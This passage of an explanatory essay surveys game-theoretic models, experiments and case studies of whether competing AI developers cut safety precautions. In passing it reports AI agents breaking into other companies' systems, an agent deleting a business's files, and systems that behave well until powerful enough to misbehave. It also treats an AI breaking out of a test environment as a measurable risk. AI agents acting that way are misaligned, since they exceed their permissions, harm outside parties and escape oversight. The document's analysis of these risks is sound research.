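But the year before, one of the same researchers found that having fewer companies is not always safer. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studied a race in which the most reckless competitor determines the danger for everyone. One developer alone was safer than two, but two were often more dangerous than five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are more competitors. With *N* competitors, the incentive to loosen restrictions depends partly on (*N*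 − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two competitors and 0.16 for five.

In all of these models, competition is more dangerous than a single developer, at least when that developer cares about surviving. The effect of adding more rivals differs between models. A monopoly on very powerful AI would also have dangers that none of these models includes, such as one company gaining too much power.

Polborn also explains why developers could risk extinction for a commercial prize. If a small technical advantage almost guarantees victory, competitors will drop nearly all their restrictions, even when they fear catastrophe far more than they value winning. Each time a developer loosens its restrictions slightly, it adds a little danger but greatly improves its chance of winning, and rivals then do the same.

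### Don't customers and courts reward safety?

The main objection to all these models is that they leave out much of what makes ordinary companies careful. Customers avoid products that hurt them, victims can sue, and a bad accident can ruin a company's reputation. A developer might then win the race because its AI is safer.

This is partly true. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an AI developer that sells access to several competing businesses. One might be a travel agency whose chatbot could give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such advice would damage the agency's reputation, so the agency will spend money making the chatbot safer or pay the developer more for a better model. Competition encourages this because each business wants fewer accidents than its rivals. Tsoy found that these businesses generally invest more in safety than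 would maximise the industry's total profits.

The developer has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. It pays the full cost of making its AI safer before it negotiates with its customers, who keep part of the benefit, so it may invest too little. In Tsoy's model, legal minimum standards raise safety, though very strict ones could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

Tsoy's results apply only to smaller errors and explicitly exclude catastrophic risks. Customers can punish a company whose chatbot gives bad advice because they notice the harm, know which product caused it and are still there to buy from someone else. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Harm may also fall on people who never bought the product, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image.

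Liability is also limited because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could spend $1 billion on a test that would lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

- The test is worth 0.1% × $10 trillion = $10 billion to society.
- It is worth at most 0.1% × $500 billion = $0.5 billion to the owners.

The owners would skip it, even though society would gain ten times what it costs. A start-up that is running out of money has even less to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* argues that the owners and managers of AI start-ups, despite high valuations, probably feel this pressure to survive as well as pressure to dominate the market.

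After an extinction, there would be no customers to lose and no courts to award damages. AI company leaders would die too, which is surely their strongest selfish reason to be careful. But they would also die if a rival caused the disaster, so this fear restrains them only to the extent that their own caution makes everyone safer. The models already include this fear. In the 2013 race, a disaster is the worst outcome for every team, yet the leading team still cuts its precautions.

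Markets could help indirectly if smaller accidents happen before a catastrophe and have the same causes. If an AI agent deletes a business's files, the business will demand better control over such agents, which might also help prevent a catastrophe. This pressure would not help with a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave, because customers would have nothing to complain about before then.

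*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks. This would make developers pay for some of the danger in advance and give insurers a reason to insist on minimum precautions. But an insurer would never have to pay a claim for human extinction, so it has no financial reason to charge for that risk. Insurance would make developers more careful about extinction only where the same precautions also prevent smaller disasters that insurers would have to pay for.

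## When do rivals hold back, in theory and in experiments?

Competing developers can hold back without any law if each can see what the other is doing and the danger is large enough to threaten both businesses. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) differs from the work of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan by letting two companies change speed at any moment and react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh wanted to know when companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace.

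### A race against a rising safety threshold

Each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate *g*, which is slower than full speed. The threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can handle at the time.

There is no danger while both companies are below the threshold. Once the more capable one passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the danger immediately, because the risky system still exists and the company has to wait for safety to catch up.

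Until a disaster happens, each company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α (alpha) and shrinks as its rival's capability grows, at a smaller rate β (beta). If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, one unit of progress raises a company's own profit by about 65% and cuts its rival's by about 26%. If both companies advance by one unit, both profits rise by about 22%.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategies:

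- **Racing.** The company goes at full speed whatever happens.
- **Pacing.** A company that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. A company that is ahead may go a little further, but then pauses until its rival or the safety threshold catches up. Once the companies are level at the threshold, both advance at speed *g* and run no risk.

A strategy is stable if neither company could gain by abandoning it alone. What is stable depends on the effective hazard, which sums up the danger of a full-speed race in one number. (It is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a company as it is under the actual, changing hazard.)

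| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing |

### When pacing pays

Two companies that race from the threshold make 1 − *g* more progress each year than two that pace, and each unit of joint progress adds α − β to the growth of their profits. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to annual growth, and in return both companies accept the hazard. Joint pacing pays when the hazard is at least as large as the extra growth. With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, the boundary is:

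(1 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.1, or a hazard of about 10% a year.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies count only their own lost profits, so danger below this level is low only from the companies' point of view. A hazard of 8% a year adds up to a 55% chance of disaster within ten years, yet both companies would choose to race even if they could sign a binding agreement not to. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if companies also counted the harm to society.

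Faster progress on safety makes pacing more attractive, because a company that keeps to the safe speed gives up less. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower boundary would fall from 10% to 4%, and the companies facing an 8% hazard could sustain a safe pace. But *g* is fixed in this model, so a company can't speed up safety research by spending more on it.

### Why a shared benefit is not enough

Suppose the hazard is 15% a year, α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and *g* is 0.5. Suppose also that the companies discount future profits at 30% a year, which is high, though the model needs a rate above α − β. Starting from the threshold, each company's future is worth this many times its current annual profit:

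- if both pace, 1/(0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 5
- if both race, 1/(0.3 + 0.15 − 0.2) = 4

Both companies would be better off pacing, but racing is also a stable outcome. If the two are level and one always races, the other gains nothing by slowing down, because its rival will cross the threshold anyway.

A company in the lead can reduce the danger by slowing alone, at least until its rival catches up. But it then loses (1 − *g*)α, or 25% a year, in growth to avoid a hazard of 15%. When both companies slow down, each loses only 10%, because its rival's product also improves more slowly, which offsets part of the loss. The hazard in this example therefore justifies slowing together but not alone.

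The gain from racing can be very small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races at once and 0.3396 if it slows down, a loss of 1.5%. A company that maximises profit will still race, but one that cares even slightly about harm to other people might not.

A company keeps pacing because of what it expects its rival to do. In one version of the strategy, both companies pace until either speeds up, and then both race forever. The threat is believable at middling danger because racing is the best response to a rival that races. A company tempted to speed up therefore keeps pacing, since that leads to a future worth 5 rather than 4. But if each company expects the other to race, both will race, even at the same level of danger.

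An agreement to slow down is also easier to keep if the companies make it early, before they get too far ahead of safety research. With these numbers, if safety research would need more than about a year to catch up, both companies would rather keep racing than wait through a risky pause with no growth.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, competitors race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. If the chance of disaster is the same whoever goes first, it counts equally against racing and waiting, so a worse disaster gives competitors no more reason to wait.

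The disagreement is about whether waiting can persuade a rival to wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models countries that choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. Under some conditions a race is the only stable outcome, but under others both countries prefer a joint pause. To pause, each has to trust the other to stop too.

### Hidden models and mutual trust

Companies can respond to their rivals only if they know what those rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that see a rival's new model only when the rival releases it, after a fixed delay. One company can then race in secret for the whole delay, and it keeps its lead even after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

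In the example with a 15% hazard, their formula for the value of racing in secret simplifies to 10 − 6e^(−0.1*L*), where *L* is the delay in years:

| Delay before the rival finds out | Value of racing in secret | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 year | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 years | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 3 years | 5.6 | 5.0 |

Pacing breaks down once the delay exceeds about 1.8 years. The inputs are invented, so the exact figure means little, but longer delays always make secret racing more tempting. Pacing holds under any delay only if the danger is high enough that no other strategy is stable.

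AI companies often keep the abilities of their internal models private, and this hidden progress makes AI development harder to pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let outside evaluators, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), track their internal work. A company might agree out of self-interest, because its rival has less reason to race when it can see that nobody is secretly getting ahead.

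But seeing a rival's progress may not be enough. In *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper in which a company that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh also let each company suspect that its rival might be irrational and never stop. Both companies race until disaster strikes if trust is low, but two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever if it is high.

When trust is moderate, better monitoring can at first make things worse. A company that will quickly learn of its rival's decision to stop risks little by waiting for it, and if both wait, neither stops. Monitoring has to become even faster before stopping early is stable again.

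### The evolutionary models behind the experiment

Real companies may not calculate as carefully as the ones in these models. Evolutionary game theory assumes less calculation. Players try strategies and tend to copy those that earn more. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses it to model a race in which developers choose Safe or Unsafe in each round. Unsafe work is faster, but a developer that chooses it may lose everything it has earned. Some simulated developers always choose Safe, some always choose Unsafe, and others start with Safe and then copy their rival's last move.

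When the race is short and the prize is large, the result depends on the chance *p* that a developer who always chooses Unsafe loses everything. If Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast:

- When *p* is below 33%, Unsafe spreads, and developers earn more on average than if all were safe.
- When *p* is between 33% and 78%, developers would earn more if all were safe, but Unsafe spreads anyway.
- When *p* is above 78%, Safe spreads.

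The 33% comes from comparing an all-Unsafe population with an all-Safe one. The Unsafe developers reach the prize 1.5 times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*, so they do better if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is more than 1. Han and colleagues conclude that rules to enforce safety in a short race are needed only in the middle range. But this conclusion considers only the benefit to developers, because the model leaves out everyone else.

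The need for rules may also depend on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* that Unsafe play became much less common when a few developers had far more connections than the rest. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on a few companies.

### What people did in the race

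In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved them forward 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's last choice and progress.

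The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan for the end. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each. Each round also paid a few points:

- 1 point each if both chose Safe
- 2 points each if both chose Unsafe
- 2.4 points for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe if they chose differently

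Unsafe choices built up a risk of a setback:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

Only players who won or tied faced this risk, and a setback wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, someone in the 60% group who won a nine-round race after choosing Unsafe six times would have had a 40% chance of losing everything.

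Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give these average earnings, in points, for a player who makes the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player who has to stick to one choice does best by matching the rival's choice. Fudenberg and Koh's companies face the same difficulty when the danger is moderate. Both players do best if both play safe, but a player who expects the other to be unsafe has a reason to be unsafe too.

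Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions: that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. The margin of error on the difference is roughly 6 points, so the experiment may have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

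The researchers added the 10% group later, without preregistering it, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This suggests that people do respond to risk when the contrast is large enough, but the evidence is weak. The gap was barely significant, and not significant after controlling for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69% of players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

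### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Their main regression covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round on.

The clearest finding was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In a simple version of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

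Some pairs may have taken more risks than others throughout the race, which could explain some of the apparent copying. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for this in a separate analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by only about 1.3 for a player who had last chosen Safe, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker still, although it gave the paper its title. In the fullest regression, if both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.3. If position had no effect, a result this strong would appear by chance about 5% of the time. In a version that left out players' first moves, that probability was 11%. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

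Fernández Domingos and Han say these results show associations, not causes. A better test would have a computer play the rival and choose Unsafe at random, so that nothing else about the pair could explain how the person responded.

### A risk that fell only on the player

The setback in this experiment harmed only the player who had taken the risk. If the winner lost everything, the rival kept their own earnings, and nobody outside the game suffered. The experiment therefore tests whether competition makes people gamble with their own money, but it can't show whether they would gamble with other people's lives.

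Choosing Safe also protected players much better than caution would protect an AI developer. A player who always chose Safe had no risk of a setback, whatever the rival did, while a careful developer could still die in a catastrophe that a rival caused. In that respect the players had a stronger selfish reason to be careful, yet they chose Unsafe more than half the time.

But the participants were playing for only a few pounds. People who take a 40% chance of losing £2 might behave very differently if they could lose their company or their family. They might also hold back more if a setback hurt their rival or a stranger, because many people dislike harming others. The experiment offers some evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, but we cannot use its 56% figure to estimate how often the head of an AI company would cut corners.

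### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, they chose Unsafe at very different rates:

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
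| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

The models played differently in ways the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is close to what would earn a pair of players the most. GPT-5-nano rarely chose Unsafe at any level of risk. GPT-5.4-nano's average was very close to the human average, but it did not share people's strong tendency to follow a rival's last move.

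People also varied much more than any one model. A computer analysis sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play. All 11 appeared among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A developer or regulator who simulated rival companies with one model could therefore get a much narrower range of behaviour than real people would show.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The models in the table may have done better, but a model can make a sensible-looking choice without having followed the race.

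The number of competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time in races with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. These tests were small, and adding players also changed the payoffs, so the results are poor evidence about whether having more competitors makes a race more dangerous.

The models' instructions mattered far more. When Pham and colleagues described the executive in charge of the company as highly willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the models' share of Unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points. People's own willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played. A model's caution in this race depended heavily on its instructions, so its choices are weak evidence of whether it would be cautious when working for a company in a hurry.

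## Does optimism bias lead developers to underestimate the danger?

In the race models, developers know how dangerous their work is and choose to accept the risk. Real developers could also take too much risk by mistake. Business founders tend to admit that ventures like theirs often fail while expecting their own to succeed. AI developers may be similarly overconfident about their ability to control what they build, though nobody has measured whether they are.

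### What optimism bias is

Optimism bias is the tendency to judge one's own prospects as better than the evidence or other people's results warrant. In the classic demonstration, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. They tended to think they were more likely than their classmates to own a home or live past 80, and less likely to divorce or develop a drinking problem. The students in a class can't, on average, have better chances than their classmates, so some of them were probably wrong.

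Weinstein's second study suggested that people are optimistic partly because they know their own advantages but forget that others have advantages too. He asked students to list whatever made certain events more or less likely to happen to them, then showed these lists to other students. Reading the lists made those students less optimistic, but did not eliminate their optimism.

In later studies, people usually compared themselves with the average person on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, show that this scale can make perfectly accurate people look optimistic. About 6% of people in Britain get lung cancer. Suppose that everyone knew their own future, that the 6% circled +3, and that the other 94% circled −1. The average answer would be:

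0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would mistake this negative average for optimism, although nobody had answered wrongly. The answers would average zero only if the unlucky 6% could circle a number above 15.

Harris and colleagues describe two more problems. Small samples tend to include too few of the people who will suffer a rare event. People also tend to think rare events are more common than they are. Someone who overestimates how many people get a disease, and then sees that she has none of its warning signs, will sensibly put her own risk below her inflated estimate of the average. When Harris and colleagues controlled for these problems in five studies, they found no remaining optimism.

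Weinstein and three colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013). They replied that it applies mainly to studies that average a group's answers about how they compare with the average person, and that it is weaker than it seems even there. The dispute is a good reason not to assume that everyone is too optimistic about everything. To judge AI developers, we need evidence about people in a similar position.

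### People who bet on their own skill

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, mostly by starting or buying a firm. The owners rated the odds of success out of 10, both for their own business and for "any business like yours".

| | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds (out of 10) | 8.1 | 5.9 |
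| Share giving 7 or more | 81% | 39% |
| Share giving 10 | 33% | 11% |

Only 5% of owners thought their chances were worse than those of similar businesses, while 68% thought they were better. Earlier studies found that 50% to 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. Poorly prepared owners were just as confident as the rest. Education, experience, starting capital and other factors that help a business explained only about 1% of the variation in confidence.

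Accurate odds out of ten average out to the actual success rate, so the problem with the lung cancer scale doesn't arise here. If 59% of owners were certain to succeed, the rest were certain to fail, and all of them knew it, they would answer 10 and 0 respectively, and the average would be 5.9. A stronger objection is that the typical owner had already been in business for a year, so the sample excluded the firms that failed fastest, and the remaining firms had better prospects than a new one. Another is that an owner who sells a business may have succeeded. These objections could justify some of the gap, but hardly a third of owners being certain of success.

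Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether this kind of confidence draws too many people into a market. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), players decided at the same time whether to enter a market with a fixed number of winners. The top-ranked entrants shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. With four winners, nine entrants would break even as a group (50 − 5 × 10 = 0), and a tenth would make the group lose money overall.

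In some rounds entrants were ranked at random, and in others by their scores on a test of skill. More people entered when skill decided the ranking, especially in groups who had signed up knowing that skill would count. Players seemed to take into account how many others would enter, but many apparently expected to make money themselves even though they expected the average entrant to lose money. They forgot that the other players had also signed up because they thought they were good at the test. The founder of an AI company likewise competes mostly with people who think they are unusually capable and careful.

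The market-entry result is less reliable than the founder survey. Most of the original sessions included only men, and two similar later experiments with both men and women did not reproduce the main finding. Grieco and Hogarth offer another explanation, supported by their own experiment: people like uncertain bets that depend on something they are competent at, even if they don't overrate themselves.

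Other experiments have found that too many people enter contests at easy tasks, while hard tasks discourage people from entering. People tend to overestimate how well they will do at a hard task, but they overestimate other people even more. Controlling a machine smarter than its makers is presumably very hard, so if developers follow this pattern, they will expect their rivals to do better at it than they will themselves.

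That changes if developers think the task is easier than it is. According to If Anyone Builds It, the heads of AI companies tend to be attached to some appealing general idea of why they will have little trouble with control. The website compares them to a contractor who has never built a bridge but puts the chance of delays at 20%. This is a critic's description of people he opposes, but something like it would have to be true for the market-entry result to apply.

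### Who joins and who leaves

A company's staff can be too hopeful as a group even if each of them has thought carefully. Suppose ten engineers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at these figures, in per cent:

1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50, 67

The ten engineers' average estimate is 20%. If the three most worried refuse to work for an AI developer, the average among the other seven is 7.6% (53/7). If the engineer who said 20% later resigns out of worry, it falls to 5.5% (33/6). The company is now much more optimistic than the profession it hired from, even though nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly. Its staff will also hear fewer objections from colleagues.

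If Anyone Builds It argues that the people who founded the AI companies were those less worried about the danger. Some people were already worried in 2015 that controlling superintelligence would be as hard as launching a rocket, and "None of them founded OpenAI." Fortune (2026) notes that several researchers, mostly from OpenAI, have since resigned with public warnings.

But selection can also make a group more fearful, as it probably did with the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Some people also join AI companies because they worry about AI. Anthropic has long presented itself as the developer most concerned with safety, so it presumably attracts such applicants.

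Resignations don't always remove worried people from the industry. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a public warning, but he signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development as an Anthropic employee. The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Google is far larger than Anthropic, so worried employees seem to be more concentrated at some companies than others. If so, the industry might have one cautious developer and several confident ones, and the confident ones could still determine how fast AI is developed.

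### Pay, status and the second look

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence partly by whether one would like it to be true. It doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose a safety researcher has five reassuring test results and five alarming ones, and two of each kind have flaws that she would find if she rechecked them. Her company is about to release the model and the value of her shares depends on the release, so she rechecks only the alarming results and discards the two flawed ones. She now has five reassuring results and three alarming ones. If she had rechecked everything, she would have had three of each.

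AI staff have plenty to gain from believing that their work is safe enough. If Anyone Builds It mentions salaries of six or seven figures, the company of important people, and power and fame for those on the winning side. Cooper and colleagues also point to what psychologists call post-decisional bolstering, the tendency to exaggerate the merits of an option after choosing it. The typical business owner in their survey was working at least 60 hours a week. Someone who has given up that much for a business has a strong motive to believe it will succeed, and the same goes for a researcher who has spent ten years at an AI company.

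Fear of dying doesn't reliably stop people from underestimating a danger. Thomas Midgley, who promoted leaded petrol and insisted that it was safe, gave himself lead poisoning. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. If Anyone Builds It tells both stories to show that engineers can harm themselves through optimism. Two stories can't show how common this is, but they weaken the argument that AI leaders must be judging the danger well because their own lives are at risk too.

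Motives can also lead people to overestimate the danger. A safety researcher's importance depends on AI being a real threat, and a company that sells itself as the careful one looks more valuable if its rivals look dangerous. Researchers also disagree about how strongly people favour good news in general. Many experiments have found that people change their beliefs more after good news than after bad, but some psychologists think the experiments' methods produced this result.

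### The unilateralist's curse

If several developers could each build the same system and all of them care only about the common good, the one who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to build it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

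Let the system's true value to the world be −1, where zero would mean that it does as much good as harm. Five developers estimate this value independently. Their errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so they are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. Each developer goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero, which takes an error of more than +1. The probability of that is:

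1 − Φ(1) ≈ 16%

Here Φ(1) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below one standard deviation above the average, about 84%. All five hold back with probability 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so at least one goes ahead with probability 58%. The danger grows with the number of developers:

| Developers | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
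| 20 | 97% |

The developers in this example have no optimism bias. If each overestimated the value by only 0.5 on average, its chance of going ahead would rise from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of the five went ahead would rise to 84%.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is one of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He assumed that others were making the same discovery, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He acted for the common good throughout, and later left the American project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

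The model only partly fits AI developers. They read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their errors are not independent. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance that any of them went ahead would fall back to 16%, so for real companies it is probably between 16% and 58%. The model also leaves out the profit from going ahead, which makes developers more likely to do it.

A developer that knows about the curse can correct for it by asking what the system is probably worth if every other developer has decided against building it. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two agents should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four agents only if its estimate is above 1. If our five developers all used a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one went ahead would fall from 58% to 11%. This works only if all of them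 do it, because a developer that raises its standard alone mostly leaves the decision to the others.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, disputes the idea that acting alone usually does harm. Acting alone has benefits. If the system's true value were +1, one of the five would almost certainly build it, however timid the other four were. An employee who exposes a danger that her colleagues want to keep quiet also acts alone. So the curse is a reason not to build AI independently only for someone who already thinks building it is probably harmful.

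The curse can also block a good agreement. Suppose a pause would be worth +1 but needs all five companies to join. Each company has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the pause harmful, so there is a 58% chance that at least one refuses.

### The *Challenger* disaster

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas burned through the joint. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching, but managers overruled them.

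Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, and managers said 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights.

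Before the accident, the flight record was little help in deciding whether the engineers or the managers were right. *Challenger*'s last flight was the 25th of the programme. The chance that the first 24 would all return safely was about 79% (0.99²⁴) if the engineers were right, and almost 100% if the managers were. Hot gas had damaged seals on several of those flights, and managers treated the safe returns as evidence that the seals could withstand it. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little comfort before the next. For the same reason, the release of several AI models without a disaster is weak evidence of safety.

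Feynman thought that NASA's managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or might have believed their own figure because they communicated so badly with the engineers. AI companies could make either mistake, but they differ from NASA in important ways. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly is 25,000 times the figure NASA's managers gave. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, also said that senior employees were more worried than junior ones (TechSpot, 2026), which may be the reverse of NASA, where managers were less worried than engineers. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have since complained that executives no longer understand the danger, which is closer to what happened at NASA.

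NASA's engineers could also base their figures on many earlier rocket failures, while AI researchers have no such record for superhuman systems. And NASA kept flying with damaged seals, whereas OpenAI paused model training after its agents broke into other companies' systems in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Do AI developers fit the pattern?

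The leading developers don't simply deny the danger. Several of their heads have publicly put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Senior executives also signed the July letter (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), which they would have had little reason to do if they saw no danger.

A high estimate can still be too low. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% is too optimistic if the true chance is 60%. But as Axios points out, there is no scientific way to determine the odds, so nobody can show that the developers' figures are underestimates by comparing them with the true odds.

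People can also state a risk without feeling it. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that many AI executives accept the arguments for extinction in the abstract but don't really expect to die. Sam Altman's reaction to the July break-in gives this some support. He had called superhuman AI a mortal danger eleven years earlier, yet he described the break-in as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and soon afterwards he said the industry might have to pace development. Coxon says many OpenAI staff similarly "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, he says, people understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly.

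This belief about rivals looks much more like optimism bias than denial does. The founders in Cooper and colleagues' study gave similar firms odds of only 5.9 out of 10 but rated their own chances higher. A developer can likewise think that AI is very dangerous in general but much less dangerous in its own hands, as the "better us than them" argument requires. Pew also found that experts in industry trust AI companies much more than university experts do, which fits this pattern.

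There is also evidence against overconfidence. Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which an overconfident developer would be unlikely to admit. Company heads have also forecast the speed of AI progress better than most other groups, though they could still be wrong about whether anyone can control the systems.

No survey has directly measured optimism bias among AI staff. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) treats employees of AI companies as a separate group, but its questions were about economic effects. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about danger but gives no separate figure for these employees. Its experts put the chance of a major AI accident or attack by 2050 at 62%, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. AI experts evidently recognize the risk of accidents,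 but employees who own shares in an AI company may judge it differently.

A survey could test this directly at fairly low cost. Researchers could anonymously ask staff at five developers how likely an AI system is to break out of a test environment within a year, both at their own company and at each of the other four. Suppose staff everywhere put the chance at 10% for their own company and 25% for each rival. The average risk across the five companies would then be 10% according to their own staff and 25% according to their rivals' staff, and these can't both be right. Staff might be underestimating the danger at their own company or overestimating it at rivals, and either mistake would make racing look more justified than it is. A year later, the researchers could count the break-outs to see which mistake staff had made.

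## What have companies done when caution was costly?

AI companies have mostly kept the precautions that required little sacrifice and made the more demanding ones depend on what their rivals do. The main exception was in summer 2026, when OpenAI paused part of its training after its agents broke into another company's systems.

A company's conduct is usually better evidence of how it weighs a danger than its leaders' warnings, because leaders can issue a warning without giving up much. But one decision can have several motives. A company may drop a precaution because its rivals are catching up, because it no longer thinks the danger is so great, or because it wants the money. It helps to ask what the company gave up with each decision and whether it would have decided the same way whatever its rivals did.

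### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

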